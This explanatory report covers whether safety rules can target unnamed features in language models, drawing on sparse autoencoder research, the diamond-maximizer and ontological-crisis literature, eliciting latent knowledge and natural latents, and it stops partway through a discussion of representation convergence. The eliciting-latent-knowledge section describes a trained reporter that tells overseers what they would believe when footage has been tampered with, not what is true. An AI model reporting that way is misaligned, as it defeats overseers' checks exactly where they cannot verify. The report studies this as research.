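# Can safety rules be written over a model's learned features when those features have no human name?

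## Background: features, dictionaries and what a rule about them must contain

A large language model is a neural network that converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The network learns these transformations in training rather than having them written by hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the transformations do, and much of their recent work breaks the lists of numbers into recurring parts called features. Some features correspond to things people have words for, such as a bridge or a scam email. Others may correspond to nothing in any human vocabulary. Safety rules are normally written in words, such as a rule that the system must not help build a weapon or deceive its user. If the network's categories differ from those of the people who write the rules, a rule in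 words can fail to cover what it was meant to cover. This report asks whether engineers could write the rule over the features themselves, including features that nobody can name.

### Activations and directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position. A list of two numbers marks a point in a plane, and a list of several thousand marks a point in a space with that many dimensions, where lengths and angles work the same way. A feature is a direction in that space that is treated as one unit of what the model represents, together with a rule for how strongly it is present.

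The idea that directions are the right units is called the linear representation hypothesis. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that, under this hypothesis, projecting an activation onto a feature's direction approximately measures the feature's strength, and adding the direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour to match. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have found representations that no single direction captures.

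Suppose a network's activations are pairs of numbers. On some input the activation is (3, 4), and a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The feature's value is found by multiplying the two pairs entry by entry and adding the results: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The activation also has length 5, so the feature accounts for all of it on this input.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

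*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small artificial networks why features do not each have their own neuron, and so cannot be found by going through the neurons one by one. When each feature is present only rarely, training fits more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions that represent the features then cannot all be at right angles, and a single neuron responds to several unrelated things.

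A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from the company Anthropic. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature *i* from the activation *x*:

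f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is a learned list of reading weights, b_i is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the features' directions d_i, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average over a great many activations:

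‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The left-hand term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The right-hand term adds a penalty of λ for every unit of feature strength, so the SAE does best when it rebuilds an activation accurately with little total feature strength. Neither term uses words or human categories.

The two-number example shows how the penalty on feature strengths selects a direction. Suppose an SAE has three features, with directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). It can rebuild (3, 4) exactly with either 5 units of (0.6, 0.8) or 3 units of (1, 0) and 4 of (0, 1). The penalty is 5λ for the single feature and 7λ for the pair, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. With one active feature of strength *a*, the loss is (5 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 5 − λ/2, so for λ = 1 the SAE gives 4.5 where the true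 strength is 5. Templeton and colleagues call this systematic underestimate shrinkage and think it significantly harms the method.

A common variant, the top-k SAE, avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty. It keeps the *k* largest feature strengths for each activation and sets the others to zero. Barez and colleagues report that *k* is usually between 32 and 150. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used the penalty λ instead of a fixed *k*, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

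An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned, and the dictionary's size is the number of those features. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The researchers chose these sizes with compute budgets in mind, and nothing in the activations showed how many features there were to find.

### When two features count as the same

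Two dictionaries trained on the same model will each contain millions of directions. Researchers usually compare these directions by cosine similarity, which for directions of length one is again the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The cosine similarity of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) it is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Researchers usually call two features from different dictionaries a match when their cosine similarity is 0.7 or more, so only the first pair matches.

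This threshold of 0.7 is lax in a plane, where about one random pair of directions in four would pass it. In a space of several thousand dimensions, random directions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance. Even so, matching features are not identical. The activation (4, −3) has a component of exactly 0 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and 1.4 along its match (0.8, 0.6), so the first feature is absent while the second is present.

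The comparison also makes sense only within one network, or between networks whose activation spaces have been aligned. *Toy Models of Superposition* explains that in a layer where no operation singles out individual neurons, one can rotate every activation, rotate the weights to compensate, and get a network with identical behaviour. For example, a quarter turn moves a feature's direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between the two directions is zero, although the feature does the same job in both networks.

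### Discovery comes before naming

When training ends, each feature has a direction, an encoder rule and an index in the dictionary. It doesn't yet have a label, a natural-language description added afterwards. Templeton and colleagues identify features by dictionary and index, so their best-known feature is 34M/31164353. Nobody could tell that it responds to the Golden Gate Bridge without looking at the texts that activated it most strongly. Feature 3 in the smallest dictionary was likewise found to respond to transit infrastructure. Most features never get this much individual attention, and other language models now write most of the labels.

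*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this order of work, in which researchers decompose the network, describe the parts and then test the descriptions, as reverse engineering. In the older approach, researchers start with a human concept, gather labelled examples of it, and search the activations for something that tracks it, so they can find only what somebody has already thought of. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers at first assumed that it would represent each square as holding a black or a white piece, but it represented the square as holding a piece of the player to move or of the opponent. An unsupervised method would not have started from the wrong assumption.

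The Othello category was unexpected but easy to describe once somebody had spotted it. Other categories may have no words to describe them. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across different contexts, and say that concepts "need not admit a natural human description". A few pages later they tie the word "feature" to human-interpretable concepts. This fits poorly with their definition of a concept, because a direction for a nameless concept would then not count as a feature. People who train SAEs call every entry in the dictionary a feature, and the question of unnamed features needs that broader meaning.

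An entry can lack a name for different reasons. Nobody may have looked at it, or people may have looked but have no word for the real thing it tracks. There may also be nothing to name. About 65 per cent of the features in the 34-million-feature dictionary were never active over a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary. Without further tests, we can't tell whether a feature that people struggle to describe is a machine concept or a by-product of the training method.

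### The parts of a rule

A specification is an explicit, checkable condition that a system must satisfy. For example, a specification might require feature 34M/25499719 to stay below a strength of 2 on requests from unverified users. Templeton and colleagues found that this feature relates to the production of biological weapons, but the limit is invented. The rule refers to a feature and sets a limit on it, and there is a reason behind the limit.

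Software needs neither the reason nor the label to check the condition. It computes the feature's strength, compares it with 2, and raises an alarm if the condition is met. Deleting the words "biological weapons" from the records would not change the result of any check. In this limited sense, one can write a rule over an unnamed feature. The difficulties are making sure the rule keeps referring to the right feature and having good reason to write it.

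Attaching a rule to a feature is difficult because a useful rule must still identify the same feature after developers update the model or train a new dictionary. An index number is not enough, because reordering an SAE's features changes their numbers but not the activations it rebuilds. A direction stays the same under reordering but, as the quarter turn shows, may mean nothing in another network. Even on the same network, a new dictionary may not contain the old feature. Barez and colleagues note that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when only the random seed of the training run changes. Replacing a lost feature with its match can also change which activations exceed a limit. The activation (3, 4) has a value of 5 along the original direction and 4.8 along the match, so it would exceed a limit of 4.9 before the replacement but not after.

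A name helps an engineer find a feature again when the dictionary changes. If a new dictionary no longer has feature 31164353, which represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the engineer can run texts about the bridge through the model and see which features activate. For an unnamed feature, the engineer has to use its direction, stored inputs that used to activate it, or its effects on the model's output.

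A rule must also state who judged the feature dangerous and on what grounds. Templeton and colleagues warn against basing that judgement on the feature's label alone. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and a feature that responds to deception may be involved in any of them. One of their own results shows how a label can mislead. When they asked the model how to synthesise methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal was a general harm feature, which is also active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft and violence. A regulator who capped that feature because of its label might well have weakened the refusal.

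The scam email feature behaved more as its label suggests. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote a fraudulent request for money that it would otherwise have declined to write. One could collect this kind of evidence about what a feature does even if the feature had no label, but somebody would still have to recognise the output as fraud. Sharkey and colleagues similarly argue that evaluations that look inside a model may need human judgement to settle which features are "supposed" to matter to a task.

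### The hope of a complete list

Early work on features aimed to support claims about all of a model's features, beyond rules about single ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* asked how anyone could be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate. Tests of behaviour cover only the inputs somebody tries. The paper proposed to "identify and enumerate over all features", which would allow statements of the form "for every feature in this model, ...". Such statements would be a significant step towards showing that the model lacks certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation. They might also catch "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had thought to test for. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, repeated the hope that a complete set of features would provide "a hook to enumerate over", but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

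A rule written over a dictionary cannot cover what the dictionary leaves out, which may be a great deal. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their 34 million features were orders of magnitude short of a full list for the one layer they studied. They expected that a full list for all layers would, with their methods, take much more computing power than training the model had. What a dictionary leaves out also matters to the model's performance. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

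A rule against one particular feature doesn't require a complete list of the model's features. Claiming that the model contains nothing dangerous requires both a complete list and a judgment on each feature. Sharkey and colleagues call the possibility of making such a claim "enumerative safety", and suggest that even basic descriptions might be enough to see that no component relates to biological weapons. But an unnamed feature could be on the list and correctly identified, and without a description an inspector still couldn't judge whether it was dangerous.

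## Thought experiments about machines whose categories differ from ours

An inspector who has no words for a feature will struggle to judge it, and even a rule that can be put into words works only while the machine's categories match the ones people use. AI safety researchers studied this mismatch, mostly through thought experiments, for more than a decade before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a commercial language model. In this literature, an agent's ontology is the set of categories it uses to model the world, and ontology identification is the problem of finding what a human category refers to in that model.

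### A goal defined over carbon atoms

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, introduces the problem through the diamond maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond seems to have an exact definition, which is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the programmers know only the physics of 1900, in which atoms have no parts. Their agent considers only universes made of such atoms. In its models, every carbon atom is a type-6 object with a list of the atoms it bonds to. One line of code can then specify the goal by counting the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

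Real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. Once experiments reveal this, a sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and go on counting carbon atoms. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula for it. The agent in the example can't take the step, because it can only consider universes of indivisible atoms. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in an imaginary universe outside the simulation, and what it would do in ours as a result is hard to predict.

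The line of code is a rule over a numbered internal category, much like a rule over feature 34M/25499719, and it doesn't contain the words "diamond" or "carbon". It fails even though type 6 had a clear meaning when the programmers wrote it. A change of ontology is therefore a problem whether or not a rule's categories have human names. The change doesn't require new physics. According to Arbital, an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers anything new about what they are made of. Retraining a language model could change its features in the same way.

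A named goal is easier to repair when an agent's model of physics changes. One commenter on the Arbital article calls the problem an artifact of the toy example, in which somebody writes a model of the world and points to the diamonds in it. An agent that had learned from its observations what a word refers to could repeat that learning after its model of physics changed. This is a good defence of named goals, since people keep using the word and the agent can keep learning from them. It does not cover unnamed features, because nobody uses them in conversation.

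Rebinding can also raise questions that measurement cannot answer. Once the agent has a concept of neutrons, it can distinguish carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the question arises whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Arbital compares this with asking how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the parts and abilities of human minds but not all of them. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions would settle that question one way or the other, and the choice depends on what people value. An engineer who moves a limit on an unnamed feature to a new network makes similar choices, probably without noticing.

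### De Blanc's map between ontologies

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent has an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and its old goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new one. For very small models, he worked out a procedure that automatically redefines the old goal in terms of the new ontology.

His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model is O₀ and the new one is O₁. The goal is a utility function U that assigns a number to every state of O₀.

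The procedure looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. The map is stochastic, which means that it sends each new state to a set of probabilities over old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states r that it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) U(r)

De Blanc wants the structure of the two models to determine φ, regardless of what the states are called. If the models have identical structure, φ should match their states exactly, and if their structures are nearly identical, the match should be nearly exact. He expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality. Whether different models must resemble each other in this way is an open question, and the theory of natural latents is an attempt to answer it.

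To measure the fit, he adds a second map ψ from the old states back to the new ones. Take a state in the new model, translate it with φ, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate that prediction back with ψ. The outcome should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings. The procedure therefore searches for the φ and ψ that make this total as small as possible:

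Σ_x [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over states. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and large when the approximation gives a low probability to something to which the original model gives a high probability.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and its sensors tell it whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten searches from random starting points, φ mapped the two leftmost new cells to the two leftmost old ones, and likewise for the two rightmost. It split the middle cell between the old second and third cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones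 are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would want.

The result would be less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left. The same map would then give utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. This is the carbon-14 question again, and here the arithmetic settles it by making the middle cell worth about half as much as the target, although no programmer decided that it should be.

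The procedure doesn't require anyone to understand the old states. If the programmers had penalized state 3 without knowing what it was, φ would carry the penalty over just as well. But the method needs fixed reference points, which here are the actions and sensor readings that both models share. If the search could reinterpret those too, it could swap left and right throughout and fit equally well, because a corridor has the same structure as its mirror image. The agent might then walk to the wrong end. For language models, the input and output texts could serve as fixed reference points.

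De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. He wanted a map that was as much "like an isomorphism" as possible, and he combined two existing ideas to measure this, but he did not derive the measure from a principle that would rule out others. The measure covers only one class of models, and he says the computation is intractable for large ones. He left continuous models and changes of sensor to others. The method is far from able to handle language models, whose activations are continuous.

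### The vault and its two reporters

De Blanc's programmers could read both models as lists of states, but nobody has such a list for a trained neural network. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied this harder case for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as finding a translation from the machine's picture of the world to the human one.

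Christiano and colleagues describe an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. A search procedure then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. But footage of a diamond on its pedestal looks good even if a thief has taken the diamond and altered the camera. To predict the altered footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The researchers want to train a reporter, an extra output that reads this computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

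The training could produce a direct translator, which works out human categories from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The training could also produce a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

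| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond openly | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| The thief takes it and alters the camera undetectably | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes | No |

Training can only use cases that people can check. On those cases the two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, give the same answers and have the same loss, so the data does not favour either one. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

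Christiano and colleagues tried to find training data that would favor an honest reporter over one that imitates a human viewer. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage truthfully. Those labels would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates the best reasoning any human could do about the footage. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, but training could then produce a simulator of the better-informed people. The most ambitious proposal was to have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. In the worst case, that model has no variable for diamonds, and people would not know how to use it to label anything except the footage itself. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the machine's categories are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may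 not look like categories to us.

They also tried to separate the reporters by their internal workings. A penalty on complexity can count against the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while the translator gets longer as the predictor grows, so the penalty favours the human simulator once the predictor is large enough. Training could instead penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A translator depends on details of one particular predictor, such as whether node 38 and node 187 have the same value, while a human simulator needs only the footage and so would work with many. However, a human simulator can escape this penalty by memorising a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers for every other.

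*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this argument as a theorem. The theorem covers training methods that give feedback on an agent's answers and have no preference among agents that perform equally well in training. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, such a method may produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally reports what the evaluator would believe. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, each with a unique name, so a perfect shared vocabulary would not prevent this failure.

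The vault problem counts most directly against named rules. A rule such as "never choose a plan after which the diamond is gone" relies on a reporter or a label to indicate when the diamond is gone, and that indication can be wrong exactly where people can't check it. A rule that node 38 must equal node 187 doesn't need a reporter or a label, but somebody still has to choose the nodes. An engineer who chooses them by comparing the network with labelled footage could easily end up with nodes that track how the footage looks. The unnamed rule would then have the same flaw as the human simulator, and the flaw might be harder to spot without a label to question. Another way to guard the vault is to flag plans that cause unusual internal activity, without interpreting that activity.

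### Cheap truth

A direct translator has to attach words to parts of the network, and it can do this in a great many ways. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns each word something to refer to. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, is true under some interpretation. If training rewards a translator only for making the human answers true, the translator can use any referents that fit. It might attach "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. Truth that depends only on finding a suitable interpretation is called model-theoretic truth, and the objection is that it is too easy to achieve to pick out the right translation.

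A translator that turns a network's activity into human answers can match people's labels by chance. Suppose people label 20 clips "yes" or "no" in answer to a question about a diamond, and the network has 1,000 units that are on or off at random. A given unit matches all 20 labels with a probability of about one in a million, so probably none does. But if the translator can combine three units and answer "yes" when an odd number of them are on, it has about 166 million combinations to choose from. On average, about 158 of these will match every label, although none has anything to do with diamonds. More labels would eliminate these combinations, but a more flexible translator could find others.

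In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result about a method used in interpretability research. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then replace one variable's value with its value on another input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network passes this test for any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored 100 per cent on a test for an algorithm that identifies which person in a sentence is the indirect object.

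The problem does not arise if the translation has to be linear, which is somewhat reassuring for people who work with sparse autoencoders. But some representations appear not to be linear, and a linear translation could miss them. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They found that the translation needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, which suggests that a translation's complexity is some evidence of whether the network really uses the concept.

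Philosophers found versions of this problem long before neural networks made it practical. Hilary Putnam argued that one can match the states of any physical system to those of any abstract machine. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022) recalls his argument and avoids the problem by requiring the matching to preserve some structure. Max Newman had objected that even structure is trivial if one claims only that some relation with the right pattern exists. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) replies that the objection fails once one specifies the relation. De Blanc's method does specify it, since his maps must preserve the effects of particular actions.

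Two different things can share even a specific structure. Without its labels, a model of the solar system could pass for an old-fashioned model of the atom. One way to tell such cases apart is by their history. The name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers named it that in 1846 and other people learned the name from them. Engineers could likewise record when a feature first appears in training and follow it through later versions of the network. They could do this without describing the feature, as long as it changed gradually enough to follow.

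Another reply, from *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that it would be a miracle if networks predicted new data so well without representing, at least approximately, real things in the world. This is a reason to think that a well-trained network represents real categories, including some that people have no words for, but we cannot learn from it which direction corresponds to which category.

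A serious objection to rules that use named features is that a label is an interpretation, and a bad one can fit every example anyone has tried. The objection doesn't apply to a rule that limits the strength of one particular direction in one particular network, because that rule doesn't interpret anything. It applies again when an engineer moves the rule to another network, because a flexible enough map between the networks can match almost any feature in the new one to the original feature.

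### Where would the values come from?

The other objection concerns an automated ontology identifier, a tool that would find human concepts in networks without human help. It would take a predictor and a limited set of easy cases with correct answers, and produce a reporter. The reporter would be guaranteed never to output "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to output "yes" for at least one case outside the easy set.

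We can repeat this small step. Every new "yes" is certain to be correct, so we can add that case to the easy ones. The tool then runs again on the larger set, with a new predictor if necessary, and adds at least one more case. If we can always find suitable predictors, the process stops only when the combined reporters answer every case correctly.

Some of those cases would be very strange. For example, an operation might turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs all work, but it will starve because its body can't use any food on Earth. Most owners would say the dog is not healthy, but a diamond that has undergone the same change is still a perfectly good diamond. The difference comes from what people want from dogs and from diamonds. The easy cases contained only factual questions, so it is unclear how the tool could have learned where to stop extending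 each concept. Proponents of the argument conclude that no tool could give both guarantees from a narrow set of examples. They have not proved this or shown that the repeated process would reach its end point.

One commenter replied that the information came from the argument's own assumptions, which were that every case has a correct answer and that a tool always gets closer to it without error. The same commenter doubted that every case needs an answer, since a reporter could label the strange ones "ambiguous" and a planner could stick to plans under which the diamond is clearly safe. Another objected that the argument shifts from cases in which the question has a definite answer to cases in which the meaning of the question is in dispute. A third suggested that the process might stop by itself at some limited set, such as the logical consequences of the original answers.

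The proponents answered that a reporter also needs to know what people value to tell which cases are ambiguous. Moving, rotating and mirroring a dog are all simple geometric operations, but the first two are harmless and mirroring is fatal. Their answer seems right for a tool that must never make a mistake, but a tool with a small error rate is a different case. If each round had a 1 per cent chance of letting in a false "yes", the chance of at least one after 100 rounds would be 63 per cent, and the chain of guarantees would be worth little. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust named rules far from the examples that people have checked, but not to think that they fail close to those examples.

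A rule about an unnamed feature doesn't extend a human concept to new cases, because the network already determines when the feature is active. Someone still has to make a value judgment when deciding whether to limit the feature and by how much, because the network's structure doesn't show which features are bad.

People could instead judge a plan by its consequences. Suppose a plan involves machines so small and unfamiliar that no human category covers them, and they slightly bias events in people's brains so that people make more paperclips. Nobody could describe the machines, but people could recognise that something was steering their decisions and object to it. On this view, things that people can't describe are dangerous only if they lead to something people can recognise as bad. To justify a limit on an unnamed feature, an engineer would then have to trace its effects to a harm that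 has a name, using observations that nobody has tampered with.

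## A theorem on translating concepts between agents, and evidence that models converge

Engineers can move a limit on an unnamed feature to a new network only if both networks have the category that the feature stands for. They may not, because two models can make exactly the same predictions about everything observable while using entirely different hidden quantities, a problem popularised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this indeterminacy and observe that it is much milder in practice than it could be. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have singled out the likely meanings before they hear the word. Engineers have also grafted and merged neural networks. Different minds therefore seem to arrive at similar concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that would guarantee this.

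### Mediation and redundancy

Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with a latent variable, a quantity in the agent's model that the agent does not observe directly. Alice's latent is A and Bob's is B. The agents agree on the probability of every combination of observations, although A and B may look nothing alike.

A latent mediates between the observations if it accounts for everything that links them. Someone who knows the latent then learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁:

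P(X₁, X₂ | B) = P(X₁ | B) × P(X₂ | B)

A latent is redundant if either observation alone is enough to work it out. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. The temperature is redundant because it can be estimated very precisely from either chunk. It also mediates because the molecules move chaotically, so once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give practically no further information about the other. The speed of a particular molecule in one chunk is not a natural latent, because it can't be estimated from the other chunk.

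### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if B mediates and A is redundant, then B determines A. Because B mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent when B has any given value b, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Because A is redundant, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so A can have only one value when B = b. For example, if the temperature could still be 20 or 30 degrees with equal probability when B = b, two independent readings would differ half the time, but readings from two chunks of the same gas never differ.

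Alice may want a guarantee that her concept A is a function of Bob's latent, whatever mediating latent he uses. The theorem gives her this guarantee if A is natural, and therefore redundant. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially accounts for everything it has in common with X₂. For the guarantee to hold, A must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally well use X₂, so A must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant. Since Alice's latent also has to mediate, the concepts with a guaranteed translation are exactly the natural latents. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do.

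For natural latents, the theorem puts a proof in place of de Blanc's expectation that models of the same reality will be similar.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real variables meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about A that remains after seeing only one of the observations. The mediation error measures how strongly X₁ and X₂ are still linked for someone who knows B. Together they limit how uncertain A can be for that person:

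uncertainty about A given B ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each batch, which shows whether most of the flips were heads. The coin's bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent for anyone who knows the bias. The median is almost redundant, because the two batches give different medians only about 1.8 per cent of the time.

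Before any flips, Carol's uncertainty about the median is one bit. After seeing only the second batch, she is uncertain about the first batch's median by 0.058 bits on average. Nearly all of this comes from coins close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. Biases within 0.03 of one half make up 0.06 of the range, and the median of such a coin is uncertain by up to one bit, which gives roughly 0.06 bits. Because the mediation error is zero, someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the median by at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave a tighter bound of 0.058 bits as an exercise, and the actual value is about 0.041.

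This translation works in only one direction. The bias almost determines the median, but a median of heads is equally consistent with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent or 90 per cent of the time.

Carol's numbers do not depend on what anyone calls the median, so an engineer could test an unnamed feature for redundancy in the same way. The engineer would cut many texts in half, record whether the feature is active in each half, and estimate how much uncertainty remains about its activity in one half once its activity in the other is known. If the feature is active in half of the texts and the two halves agree 99 per cent of the time, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.08 bits. A feature that tracks the language of a text might get this result, and so might one that tracks an intent to defraud the reader, so the engineer would need another way to find out which is dangerous.

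### What the guarantee assumes

Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and some divisions work much better than others. Wentworth and Lorell note that their error bound weakens as the number of observations grows. Treating 1,000 rolls of a loaded die as two batches of 500 therefore works better than treating them as 1,000 separate observations.

The theorem also requires a natural latent to exist, and often none does. An exact one exists only if each observation alone reveals the same shared value and the observations are independent given that value. The heights of two sisters, for example, are related, but there is no shared value that each height reveals exactly. Genes and childhood diet may explain the relation, but they can't be determined from a single height. Two scientists could therefore explain the same data with different categories, and the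 theorem would not guarantee a translation between them.

The assumption of equal predictions is the hardest to meet, because people want powerful models for their better predictions. But Wentworth and Lorell require the agents to agree only in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, so they may disagree about anything else they observe. A person and a machine could predict the gas equally well even if only the machine could predict the weather.

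Now suppose the machine predicts the gas better than people do. A slow current circulates in the container, and its direction shows in both chunks, but people have never noticed it. They believe that temperature alone mediates between the chunks, while in the machine's model the temperature and the current's direction are both needed. Temperature is still redundant, because either chunk reveals it, and the machine's variables still determine it, so people can recover their own concept from those variables. But temperature does not determine the current's direction, so the machine also has a concept that no combination of people's concepts can express. An unnamed feature could be a concept of this kind.

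The vault with the diamond is a harder case. If it has two cameras and the thief feeds the same false picture to both, the content of that picture is redundant, since either feed reveals it, and it accounts for everything the two feeds have in common. Neither feed reveals the diamond's real position, so that information is not redundant. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation for the diamond's appearance on camera but not for its real position, which is what the owner cares about.

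Even a guaranteed translation may be of little use for writing rules over features, because the function by which B determines A might combine thousands of Bob's variables in a complicated way. A rule over a feature needs the other network to have one direction that does the same job. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect trained systems to represent natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that a mediator can, so a system with limited room to pass information along would tend to use it. It also contains the most information that a redundant variable can, so a system that has to cope with unreliable inputs would tend to track it. These are intuitions, and only measurements on trained networks can test them.

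### Separately trained networks agree on neighbours more than on distances

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. As evidence, they reported that the measured similarity between the representations of vision models and language models rose with the models' ability.

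Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this rise comes from how researchers measure similarity. Larger networks have longer activations, and when the number of inputs is limited, some common measures give even lists of random numbers similarity scores that increase with the lists' length. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report only the best-matching pair, so having more pairs to choose from raises the reported score by chance. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the inputs, so that one network's activation for a picture of a dog might be compared with the other's activation for a sentence about a bridge. They then counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

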